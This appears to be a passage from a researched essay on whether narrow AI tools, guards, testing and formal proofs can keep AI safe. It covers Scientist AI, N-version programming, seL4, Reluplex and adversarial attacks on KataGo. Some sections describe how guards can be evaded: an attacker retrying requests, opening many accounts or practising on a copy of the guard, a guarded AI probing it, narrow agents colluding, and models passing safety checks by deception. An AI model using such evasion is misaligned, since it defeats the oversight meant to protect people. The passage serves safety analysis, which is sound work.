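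Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied within about a week that AI could reduce the danger in less dramatic ways. A writer who reassessed Yudkowsky's whole list in the spring of 2026 agreed with most of it but sided with Christiano on this point. The writer thought the phrase "pivotal act" leads people to look for one huge act when many smaller ones might be enough. Limited AI could help researchers inspect other AI systems, make it harder for a misaligned system to gather power, or show legislators convincing evidence of the dangers. Persuading governments to pause AI development takes different, and perhaps much weaker, capabilities than destroying the world's chips.

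The same writer thought governments could hold back dangerous AI for well over two years if they were serious, because building and running the most advanced models requires hundreds of thousands of people to cooperate. One reader objected that a treaty only delays the day when somebody in a small country has enough chips. Another said that steady progress is little reassurance, because several versions of a model could pass every safety check before the next one, only slightly more able, learned to pass them by deception. The writer, who is not an alignment researcher, named no weak act that would meet Yudkowsky's conditions, but he argued that nobody needs one.

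Whether narrow tools could be enough depends largely on who does the enforcing. A chip that reports its location cannot stop anyone from building anything, but it can let governments check one another's promises, which they can then enforce with courts, customs officers and armies. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest against people who expect a tool to protect the world by itself, and weaker against people who want the tool to make an agreement enforceable, though they would still have to secure that agreement.

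### Getting the protective tools first

If many narrow tools are each to make a small contribution, they need to arrive in time. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people can influence how soon they arrive. It names three groups of tools worth speeding up: those that help people see what is coming, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems; those that help them cooperate, such as systems for negotiating or verifying treaties; and those aimed at a particular danger, such as screening for pandemic viruses.

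Speeding up a defensive tool slightly can matter because it can change which technology arrives first. Suppose that AI able to help design a virus will arrive in January, and a screening system able to catch orders for the virus's DNA will arrive in April. Speeding up the screening by four months puts the defence in place first, even though both would have existed by the summer anyway. Forethought thinks that small gains like this could matter a great deal while AI is changing quickly. The possible gain may be only weeks for popular products, but it could be many months or even years for useful tools that no company has much reason to build.

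Much of the work on these tools consists of undramatic tasks, such as collecting examples of good and bad results for a model to learn from, writing tests that show whether a tool does its job, reserving computing power for it, and persuading an institution to adopt it as soon as it is ready. A group can do most of this without permission, whereas slowing down a harmful technology may need wide agreement. Forethought thinks that about 30% of people working on reducing existential risk should already be concentrating on such tools.

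Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, describe how work on such a tool could be wasted. A company might have built the tool anyway, or might drop its own version when it sees a charity paying for one. Automation may soon make the same work almost free. New models may make the tool irrelevant, as deep learning did to older translation programs. They argue that a gain that fades within a year can still be worth having if it falls in a critical period, and they recommend looking for tools that the market neglects. They also warn that automating one field of research may speed up AI in general, leaving everybody less time to prepare, though they expect a negotiation tool to have almost no such effect.

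A tool also speeds up only the step it performs. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI that secretly prepares a lethal virus and releases it. Even if the defenders had advanced AI, clinical trials and vaccine manufacturing might still take months or years. A better vaccine-design program would then save little time. Screening DNA orders looks more promising because it happens before the virus exists.

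Anyone who wants only narrow tools would have to give up part of Forethought's list. Virus screening could be a narrow job, but helping people with moral philosophy and automating AI safety research could not. Many of the methods Forethought suggests start from a general-purpose model, which developers then train further or surround with extra software, called scaffolding, to make it better at one job. Such tools become possible as general AI advances, so people who rely on them also rely on the progress they are worried about. Some of the tools could do harm, and Forethought warns that better coordination tools might help a small group seize power.

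Yudkowsky would accept that time is valuable. He wrote in 2022 that people could probably solve the problem of aligning a superintelligence if they had a hundred years and could retry after every failure. But he disputes how much time weak tools can provide. None of these works measures that, and an extra year helps only if somebody uses it to make the next system safer.

### Narrow parts and a general whole

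A developer who needs more than any one narrow tool can do may connect several. Drexler warned that his separate services might begin to act like a single agent. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this could happen.

One risk is that narrow systems could collude. Some people think that systems such as chess programs and cancer detectors are unlikely to have the broad knowledge needed to escape human control. But narrow systems could also be agents that have their own goals and try to preserve themselves. One may be good at breaking into computers and another at persuading people. If both can reach their goals more easily by working together at human expense, cooperating is a rational choice, and no programmer has to design them to do it. A narrow agent might also find a way to make a more capable version of itself.

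Collusion requires systems with goals. The other route needs none. Bengio and colleagues discuss it as a way to misuse their own design, which only answers questions:

1. Somebody writes a short program that holds a goal and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The program asks the question-answerer what an agent with that goal would do next.
3. It carries out the answer, for instance by sending an email or running a command.
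4. It adds the result to the record and asks again.

Each answer from the question-answerer is only a prediction, but the whole arrangement has a memory, pursues a goal and acts in the world. A user could set this up by accident while trying to save effort, and someone who inspected only the question-answerer would find nothing wrong.

The same difficulty arises with any large collection of services. Testing a hundred services individually takes a hundred tests, but they form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and which groups matter depends on how customers connect them. Drexler responded to the concern about collusion by arguing that a fixed function cannot bargain with another system. That seems right for a translator that keeps no memory between jobs, but it does not address the four-step program above, which involves no bargaining.

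Supporters can still limit what the assembled system can do. Bengio and colleagues think people might operate a narrow agent safely if its actions stay within its field, such as driving a car or running the robots in a drug laboratory, and if another system checks those actions. A law could also require whoever connects the tools to test the whole system before using it. Narrow tools would then lose much of their convenience, since testing each one separately would no longer be enough.

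Bengio and colleagues also explain that companies prefer to start with a general system because learning many subjects helps a model with each one, by letting it reason by analogy between them. On their account, a set of specialists that share no knowledge may be safer than a generalist but worse at problems that span several fields. Specialists do sometimes outperform generalists in their own fields, as they have in chess and in predicting protein structures.

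### Scientist AI

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, would not be narrow. He and his colleagues say that a dangerous agent combines intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world), and they claim that removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A narrow tool has limited intelligence. Scientist AI is meant to pursue intelligence and limit the other two, according to Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, who work on the design. It would know as much as possible but have no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities.

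The system combines a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. A theory *T* that takes *L*(*T*) bits to write down gets a weight proportional to *P*(data | *T*) × 2^(−*L*(*T*)). If two theories explain the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, it gets about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight. To answer a question, the inference machine takes the weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

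The averaging is meant to make the system cautious. Suppose one theory predicts that a new chemical process will cause an explosion, and an equally good theory predicts that it won't. Ordinary training can produce a network that relies on the second theory and predicts no danger. Scientist AI should instead give a 50% chance of an explosion.

Bengio and colleagues expect this to keep goals out because each question has one correct probability, given the data and the theories. A system that always gives that number cannot choose an answer for its effect. They also propose asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, so that an election forecast, for example, cannot help bring about the result it predicts. In practice, a neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and its errors might still reflect hidden preferences. Bengio and colleagues expect the errors to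 shrink as developers use more computing power.

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guard. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and the guard blocks the action if that probability is too high. People would not need to specify harm perfectly, since the guard would assess each action under every plausible reading of the rules and block it if the risk was too high under any of them. But Bengio and colleagues say the guard must be at least as capable as the agent it watches, or the agent might evade it. If they are right, a narrow tool cannot guard against a powerful general system. A proof checker may be an exception, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

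A general system without goals could also help developers build narrow tools. It could generate training examples in one field, which they could use to train a specialist that knows nothing about hacking or persuasion. Bengio and colleagues say this would give strong assurances that the specialist could not escape human control by itself, even if it outperformed every human in its field.

Nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI works at full scale. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025, researchers had tried the methods for weighing theories only on short theories in particular fields, and the short-term plan was to adapt an existing general-purpose model into a guard. Bengio and colleagues note that aviation keeps the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours, and that AI is far from any comparable figure. Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June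 2025 to develop the idea, as Booth reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025).

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for the design on 2 July. Such a safety case can show that a system would be honest if it met certain conditions, but someone still has to build a system that meets them. Later that month, LawZero (2026) reported that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources and described them as essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

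Even a successful Scientist AI would face some of the objections to narrow tools. Customers may still prefer agents, and the four-step program above would turn Scientist AI into an agent. Gwern says he thought the danger of agents hidden inside tools was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to refuse dangerous questions, but they say laws and international treaties will also be necessary.

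## How far testing and proof can bound a malfunction

Bengio and colleagues cite aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours as a standard that AI is nowhere near meeting. Nobody has shown that aviation software meets it either. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the limit does not cover software faults. The committee that drafted the industry's software standard looked for a way to quantify those faults, found no method it could trust, and settled for rules of good practice.

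### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a tool fails at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). A tester who has seen no failures wants to claim, with confidence *C*, that the true rate is below *r*. If the rate were *r* or worse, a clean run of *t* hours would have a probability of at most e^(−*rt*), so the tester needs a *t* long enough to bring that probability down to 1 − *C*. Solving for *t* gives:

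*t* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

The formula also works for a tool that people use only occasionally, with uses in place of hours. At 95% confidence, −ln(1 − *C*) is almost exactly 3, so showing that a tool fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 uses without a failure. If the tool fails once during testing, the tester needs about 47,000 uses in all. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

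In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculate how long a tester would wait to see one failure. For a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average wait is more than a million years. Testing ten copies at once shortens it to about 114,000 years, and even with 10,000 copies it would be about 114 years.

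Some narrow tools avoid this problem because testers can run them much faster than they run in service. A flight computer reads new data about ten times a second, so testers can hardly speed it up. But if a tool gets one question a day, and testers can put ten questions a second to it, each second of testing covers ten days of use. By Butler and Finelli's figures, the testing time then falls from a million years to about 16 months. A program that screens a laboratory's occasional orders could be such a tool.

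But 16 months at that speed means more than 400 million questions, and somebody has to know the right answer to every one. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after two decades of faster computers. They found that simulating an enormous number of tests had become feasible, so the main doubt now lay in the test equipment and the program that marks the answers. If the marking program passes one bad answer in a thousand, a clean record leaves some doubt about the tool, however long that record is.

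This problem is worse for general-purpose AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that evaluators of such systems often have no agreed correct answer to judge them against. The evaluators instead compare the system with whatever people used before, which may itself never have passed a safety test.

A test record also applies to only one version of a tool. Engineers who fix a fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be sure they haven't except to run the new version for a long time. An organisation that builds on somebody else's language model may not know when its test record stops applying, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier can change the model without notice. The owner of a small, self-contained tool can keep its test record valid by leaving the tool unchanged.

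Fixing faults as they turn up gives diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures, each followed by a repair, and 1,054 units after 130. The expected time had grown less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are rare and take longer to find. In one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

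They also offer a rule for people who dislike confidence levels. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has an even chance of lasting another *t* hours. Any much stronger claim must rely on evidence besides the test, such as the record of the people who built the program. That record adds less than one might hope. If a method of building software has succeeded ten times out of ten, and we started with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is 11 in 12.

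None of this sets one limit for all software. Readers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed ceiling on reliability of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The two objected that a nuclear shutdown program can be a few lines long, while air traffic control is a vast network of interacting systems. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did set a ceiling, under which designers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. They therefore had to add separate safety mechanisms. The same approach suits narrow AI tools. If testing can show only that a tool is modestly reliable, people can design the system around it so that it doesn't need to be more reliable than that.

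### Random cases and deliberate attacks

A guard that reads requests to a powerful AI system and blocks dangerous ones might miss one dangerous request in 10,000, a rate that testers could plausibly have established. If ten million dangerous requests arrive in a year, and they arrive at random, the guard will let through about 1,000, and chance will rarely change that total by more than 60 or so. That would be an excellent result if the requests were for rude jokes but a terrible one if they were for nerve gas recipes, because each miss could do far more harm.

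The figure of 1,000 holds only if nobody is looking for the misses. An attacker who knows nothing about the guard can send varied requests until one gets through. If each try has a one in 10,000 chance, 10,000 tries have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and at one try per second they take less than three hours. If the guard always treats the same text the same way, the attacker can resend the successful request as often as they like, so the guard's miss rate for that attacker is now 100%. Real attackers should do better than blind guessing, because they can build on requests that nearly worked and share the ones that did.

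Littlewood and Strigini's conditions for a valid test explain what went wrong. The test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and a failure rate measured in one setting doesn't carry over to another. Littlewood and Strigini were thinking of ordinary differences between settings, such as an operating system that crashes more at one site than at the next, but an attacker makes the setting different on purpose.

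Operators can recover part of the protection by limiting the number of tries. Someone who gets ten attempts before the operator closes the account has only about one chance in 1,000 of getting past the guard. The limit fails if the attacker can open a thousand accounts, and it fails completely if the attacker has their own copy of the guard to practise on. The attacker might also be the AI system under guard, which could make attempts much faster than a person.

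### Why two guards' miss rates do not multiply

One remedy is to add a second guard, so that a dangerous request succeeds only if both guards miss it. If each misses one request in 10,000, multiplying the rates gives one in 100 million, which would reduce 1,000 misses a year to one every ten years. The multiplication is valid only if the guards' misses are independent, so that the second guard is as likely to catch a dangerous request the first missed as any other.

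Software engineers once hoped to get this kind of gain from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar echoes, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with a reference program's.

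Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

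The shared faults were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact mathematics this makes no difference, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared ones appeared at both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of them.

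Littlewood and Strigini describe a second way this can happen, even if people don't make identical mistakes. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one request in 100 is hard to judge, and each guard misses 1% of the hard requests and none of the easy ones. Each guard then misses one request in 10,000 overall, as before. Even if the two guards' errors on any given hard request are unrelated, both miss 1% × 1% of the hard ones, or one request in a million overall. The variation in difficulty alone raises the number of dangerous requests the pair lets through from one a decade to ten a year.

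In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of the experiment's critics of misdescribing it. The experiment did have limits, since it used student programmers, a single task, and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson claimed only that running several versions may gain less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. According to Butler and Finelli, later experiments by other researchers confirmed the main result.

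*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. It gave the original specification to 23 language models through five coding tools, and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-test screen. On a million new inputs, two or more of these 48 failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Varying the programming language did little to prevent failures on the same inputs. By Shape of Code's count, at least two Pascal programs failed together on 426 inputs, and the figures for Python and Rust were both 424. Nearly all of these must be the same inputs, since there were only 429 in total.

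Voting still helped. An average program failed 387 times in the million tests, an average group of three failed 131 times, and about two-thirds of all possible groups never failed. That reduction by a factor of three is worth a few more runs of a coding agent. But if the failures had been unrelated, the average group would have failed less than once, a reduction by a factor of several hundred.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, while Knight and Leveson thought that none of their shared faults came from the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged. If Ron and colleagues are right, two guards that work from the same list of forbidden things will share its gaps, however different their code is.

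Developers could measure how often the guards fail together instead of assuming it, but the number of tests is again a problem, because showing that a pair misses fewer than one request in 100 million takes about 300 million joint tests. A shorter test may be misleading. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. A tester who concluded from this that the versions were independent would think a group of three about 300 times safer than it is.

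Knight and Leveson suggest copying hardware engineers, who look for ways all their backups could fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the backups different. For AI guards, this favours pairing tools that work on different principles. A second program that reads text may miss the same disguised request as the first, but a fixed limit on an agent's spending doesn't depend on reading text.

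### What a proof covers

The great advantage of a proof over a test record is that it can cover every input to a program, including those an attacker would search for. Littlewood and Strigini had two reservations in 1993. The first was that proofs can contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to make these much rarer. The second was that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, while the product has to work in the real world. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no problem for which proofs already did.

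The seL4 kernel is the best-known attempt since then. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that the kernel meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines. The proof holds whatever the programs running on the kernel try to do. It assumed that the compiler translated the C correctly, that the processor worked as its manual says, and that the start-up code and a few hundred lines of hand-written machine-level code were right. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. The specification doesn't cover how long the kernel takes to do things, so the proof doesn't rule out one program guessing another's secrets by timing its work.

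These assumptions are much easier to examine than the behaviour of a whole operating system, since an engineer can write them on a page and check them one at a time. But some will sometimes be false, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property turned out not to hold.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied distributed systems whose developers had published proofs of correctness. In such systems, several computers have to keep their records consistent. The researchers still found bugs, and traced them to assumptions that the proved code relied on. The code might assume, for instance, that the operating system always saves a file in full, when a power cut can interrupt the save halfway. The findings suggest that the boundary between proved and unproved code is a sensible place to look for bugs, but they don't provide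 a bug rate that developers could apply to the next proof.

Such a rate would be valuable because of another point in the 2011 paper. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a proof is evidence about the probability that a tool is perfect, which is different from its failure rate, and that this kind of evidence is useful where two different kinds of system back each other up. Suppose that one guard is a trained network that misses one dangerous request in 10,000, and the other is a short program with a proof. Engineers are 99% sure that the short program has no flaw in its code or its specification. A request can get past both guards only if the short program is flawed, so there is a 99% chance of no misses and a 1% chance of up to 1,000 misses a year. Engineers can conclude this without assuming that the two guards fail independently on individual requests. If the short program has no flaw, it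 also doesn't matter that an attacker can find the network's weak spots. The conclusion depends on the 99% figure, which at present would be somebody's judgement.

### Proofs about neural networks

Many narrow tools are trained neural networks, which have no readable code for a proof to follow, but people can still prove things about small ones. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of the networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had built 45 small networks to replace a lookup table that took up too much memory. Each network takes in data such as another aircraft's distance, direction and speed, and scores five possible instructions: carry on, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left or turn strongly right.

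Each network has 300 internal units. A unit adds up its inputs, using weights fixed by training, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Once we know which units pass on a positive total and which pass on zero, the network reduces to simple linear formulas, and standard methods can determine whether any input leads to the wrong advice. But 300 units have 2^300 possible on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, that leaves most units undecided and splits a unit into its two cases only when it can't otherwise make progress.

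The program can check statements such as "if the other aircraft is close and coming from the left, the network advises a strong right turn". If it proves the statement, the statement holds for every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated range, which no amount of testing could establish. If the statement is false, the program produces a counterexample. A proof can therefore bound part of a tool's behaviour without explaining how the tool works.

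The proof covers only the advice the network gives, so an accident can still happen if a sensor gives a bad reading, as with the insulin pump, or if the aircraft turns more slowly than its designers expected. Proofs of this kind also usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round, as the students saw when they compared cosines.

Verification programs have since handled much larger networks, mostly ones that classify images, but they usually prove a much weaker property. They show that if someone changes a particular photograph very slightly, the network will still give it the same label. They don't show that the label was right, or how the network will treat other photographs. Verifying a guard that reads text is difficult both because the network is large and because somebody would first have to define "dangerous request" in mathematical terms. A sentence that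 is harmless in a chemistry lesson may be dangerous in a different conversation.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a way to extend proof to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro among its authors, and it calls for three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
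- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, open to checking by others, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For example, if an AI system balanced an electricity grid, the world model would contain equations for how the grid responds when a power station starts up or a line fails, and a range for how much electricity people might use. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay within half a hertz of its normal value. The AI system would propose a change, and the verifier would look for a proof that the frequency would stay in range for every level of demand the model allows. If the verifier found no proof in time, a simple backup controller would take over. Where strict proof isn't possible, the verifier could instead prove an upper limit on the probability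 of leaving the safe range, which is the kind of number Aguirre asks for.

The AI system itself could stay opaque, as with the proof checker of Tegmark and Omohundro. This approach adds an explicit model of the world, which is the part critics doubt most. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach.

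Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols. An engineer can prove that a program sorts a list because the program and the list exactly match their definitions in the proof. Nobody has such an exact model of a human body, let alone a society, and he thinks the AI dangers that people fear most involve systems of this complexity. Even with a perfect model, a prediction needs accurate measurements of the initial conditions, which are often impossible to get. He also doubts that better AI will remove these obstacles within a few years, since the problem is often a lack of data about the world rather than a lack of intelligence.

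Defenders can answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Bridge builders don't know the strength of every bolt, so they assume the weakest bolt the supplier might deliver and add a margin. A grid model can likewise cover a range of demand up to the worst plausible case, and a proof that holds for the whole range will hold for the true value if the true value lies inside it. Defenders can also restrict the method to places where good models already exist. That reply works for the grid, and probably for much other machinery. But in making it, defenders concede Dickson's point about the human body and give up hope of proving that a general-purpose assistant will never help anyone make a virus.

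Wider margins also make the advanced AI system less useful. If engineers widen the range of conditions to be safe, the verifier will find fewer proofs and the backup controller will run the grid more often. At some point the operator is paying for an AI system it hardly ever uses. How soon that happens depends on the grid, and engineers would have to build and run such a system to find out whether enough of the benefit remains.

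Dickson's remaining objection is that a proof about a physical machine is not enough for people to trust one another. Anybody can download a program and its proof and check both in private, but a proof about a physical machine describes something that somebody says they have built. A government that receives a valid proof about a foreign DNA synthesiser still has to send inspectors to see whether the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, and send them again later in case someone has altered it.

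## Experiments on whether narrow AI systems are understood

Katz and colleagues proved facts about a collision-avoidance network without knowing how it worked. Supporters of narrow tools usually hope that people can also understand how a system works, and they expect this to be easier when the system does only one thing. Several laboratory experiments test that expectation.

"Understanding" a system can mean at least three things. The weakest sense is being able to predict the system's output in cases like those already tested. A stronger sense is knowing the mechanism, meaning which parts of the system produce an output and how, well enough to predict what it will do in a new kind of case. The most demanding sense is being able to prove a limit on how often the system errs over a whole range of inputs. If a network accepts only a few million inputs, a computer can establish this limit by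 running the network on all of them and counting the errors, even if nobody knows the mechanism.

### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began looking for its weaknesses. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses both to look ahead. Developers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

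Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. Each opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the opponent improved.

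The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It reached positions in which KataGo passed too early, so the game ended while KataGo was behind on points. Training this opponent took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. But training another opponent against the repaired program exposed a more serious weakness.

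This opponent leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won 36 of 50 at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With only 50 games, the true win rate could differ from 72% by about 12 percentage points, but the weakness clearly persists even with a great deal of search.

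The opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He or she won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against four more leading Go programs.

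Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo to analyse their games for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. The ring was unlikely to come up in ordinary play, since good players have little reason to build one and KataGo had learned by playing against itself. People could therefore predict how KataGo would do in normal games, but not in games where someone played strangely on purpose. They may also have overestimated it in normal games. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, apparently without any such trick. Some followers of computer Go had thought the program was much further ahead.

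Narrowness did help the researchers, because every game of Go has a winner and a computer could score each attempted attack without a human judge. Someone looking for the worst advice a general-purpose assistant might give would first have to decide what counts as bad advice. Supporters of narrow tools can fairly claim that their failures are easier to find, even when nobody knows why they happen.

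Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. At layer 25 the network's internal numbers were fairly similar for both positions, but at layer 26 a few *channels*, each a set of numbers covering the whole board, were very different. The same channels changed when KataGo's developer later trained the program on ring positions. This gives researchers a place to look, but they still don't know what the network computes there.

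### Three attempts to repair it

Although a person who knows about the ring attack can easily teach a beginner to defend against it, superhuman Go programs have been harder to protect. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new opponents that beat all of them.

KataGo's developer had begun the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small share of the training games from hand-written ring positions. The original opponent won none of 50 games against one of the retrained versions, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues' opponent won 65% at the same setting against a version from December 2023, which had more than twice as much of this training. Its win rate fell to 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as much, according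 to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. The developer then added positions from the new attacks to the training, but a new opponent won 56% of its games against the version of May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and loses a large area as a result. The opponent that exploits it won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 they estimate it needs for superhuman play.

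For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest opponent, trained a new opponent against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat every earlier opponent, but the final opponent still won 42% of its games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended KataGo, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The training therefore made KataGo harder to beat, at least when it searched deeply.

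The third defence was to replace the network. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, which means each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained opponent won 78% of its games against it, again by capturing a ring.

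People still disagree about how the attacks work. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Gwern suggested that the newer attacks might succeed by delaying the disaster beyond what the network could foresee. KataGo's developer replied that two of them were still attacks on rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never discover a blind spot they all share. All three explanations are guesses, so understanding of KataGo remains at the weakest grade. People can predict that it will misjudge rings because they have watched it do so many times.

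A full repair may still be possible. Tseng and colleagues found that training KataGo to resist any one fixed attack took little computation, and they think training it against a large enough collection of attacks might be sufficient. In their arms race, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

### What researchers have found inside a chess program

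AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows, also learned chess by playing against itself. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, published a study of what it had learned. They recorded the network's internal numbers for a large set of positions and fitted simple formulas, called *probes*, to predict things that matter to human players, such as which side has more pieces. The probes could predict many of these things for positions that had not been used to fit them.

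Lisa Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that strong players did not already have. They gave four grandmasters positions that illustrated each candidate idea. After studying AlphaZero's moves in these positions, the grandmasters did better on similar ones. They had thus learned something from the inside of a network that nobody had designed to be readable.

These studies identify some of the concepts the network represents, but nobody can use them to predict which move AlphaZero will play in a new position or where it will blunder. A probe can also find information that the network never uses, just as the wear on a car's seats shows roughly how far the car has travelled but has no effect on the engine.

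*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sets out a stricter test for networks that predict moves in a board game. An attacker plays only legal moves and tries to make the network reply with an illegal one. In one version, the attacker picks the move that makes an illegal reply most likely, and in another, the move that makes a probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the network chooses its moves using the board representation that the probe reads, then making that representation inaccurate should also produce illegal replies. If it doesn't, the probe has found something that accompanies the mechanism for choosing moves but isn't part of it.

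For some tools, the weakest grade may be enough. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of the protein shape it predicts, and biologists use the scores to decide which parts to trust. They don't need to know how the network arrived at the shape, but the scores are only as reliable as the comparisons with real proteins that support them.

### Small networks that people can read

Researchers have got further with networks they kept small or simple. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which almost all connections are missing (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Michaud, Liao and colleagues converted trained networks into ordinary computer code (*Opening the AI black box*, 2024). Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used an account of how a network works to prove how accurate the network is (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via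 Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024).

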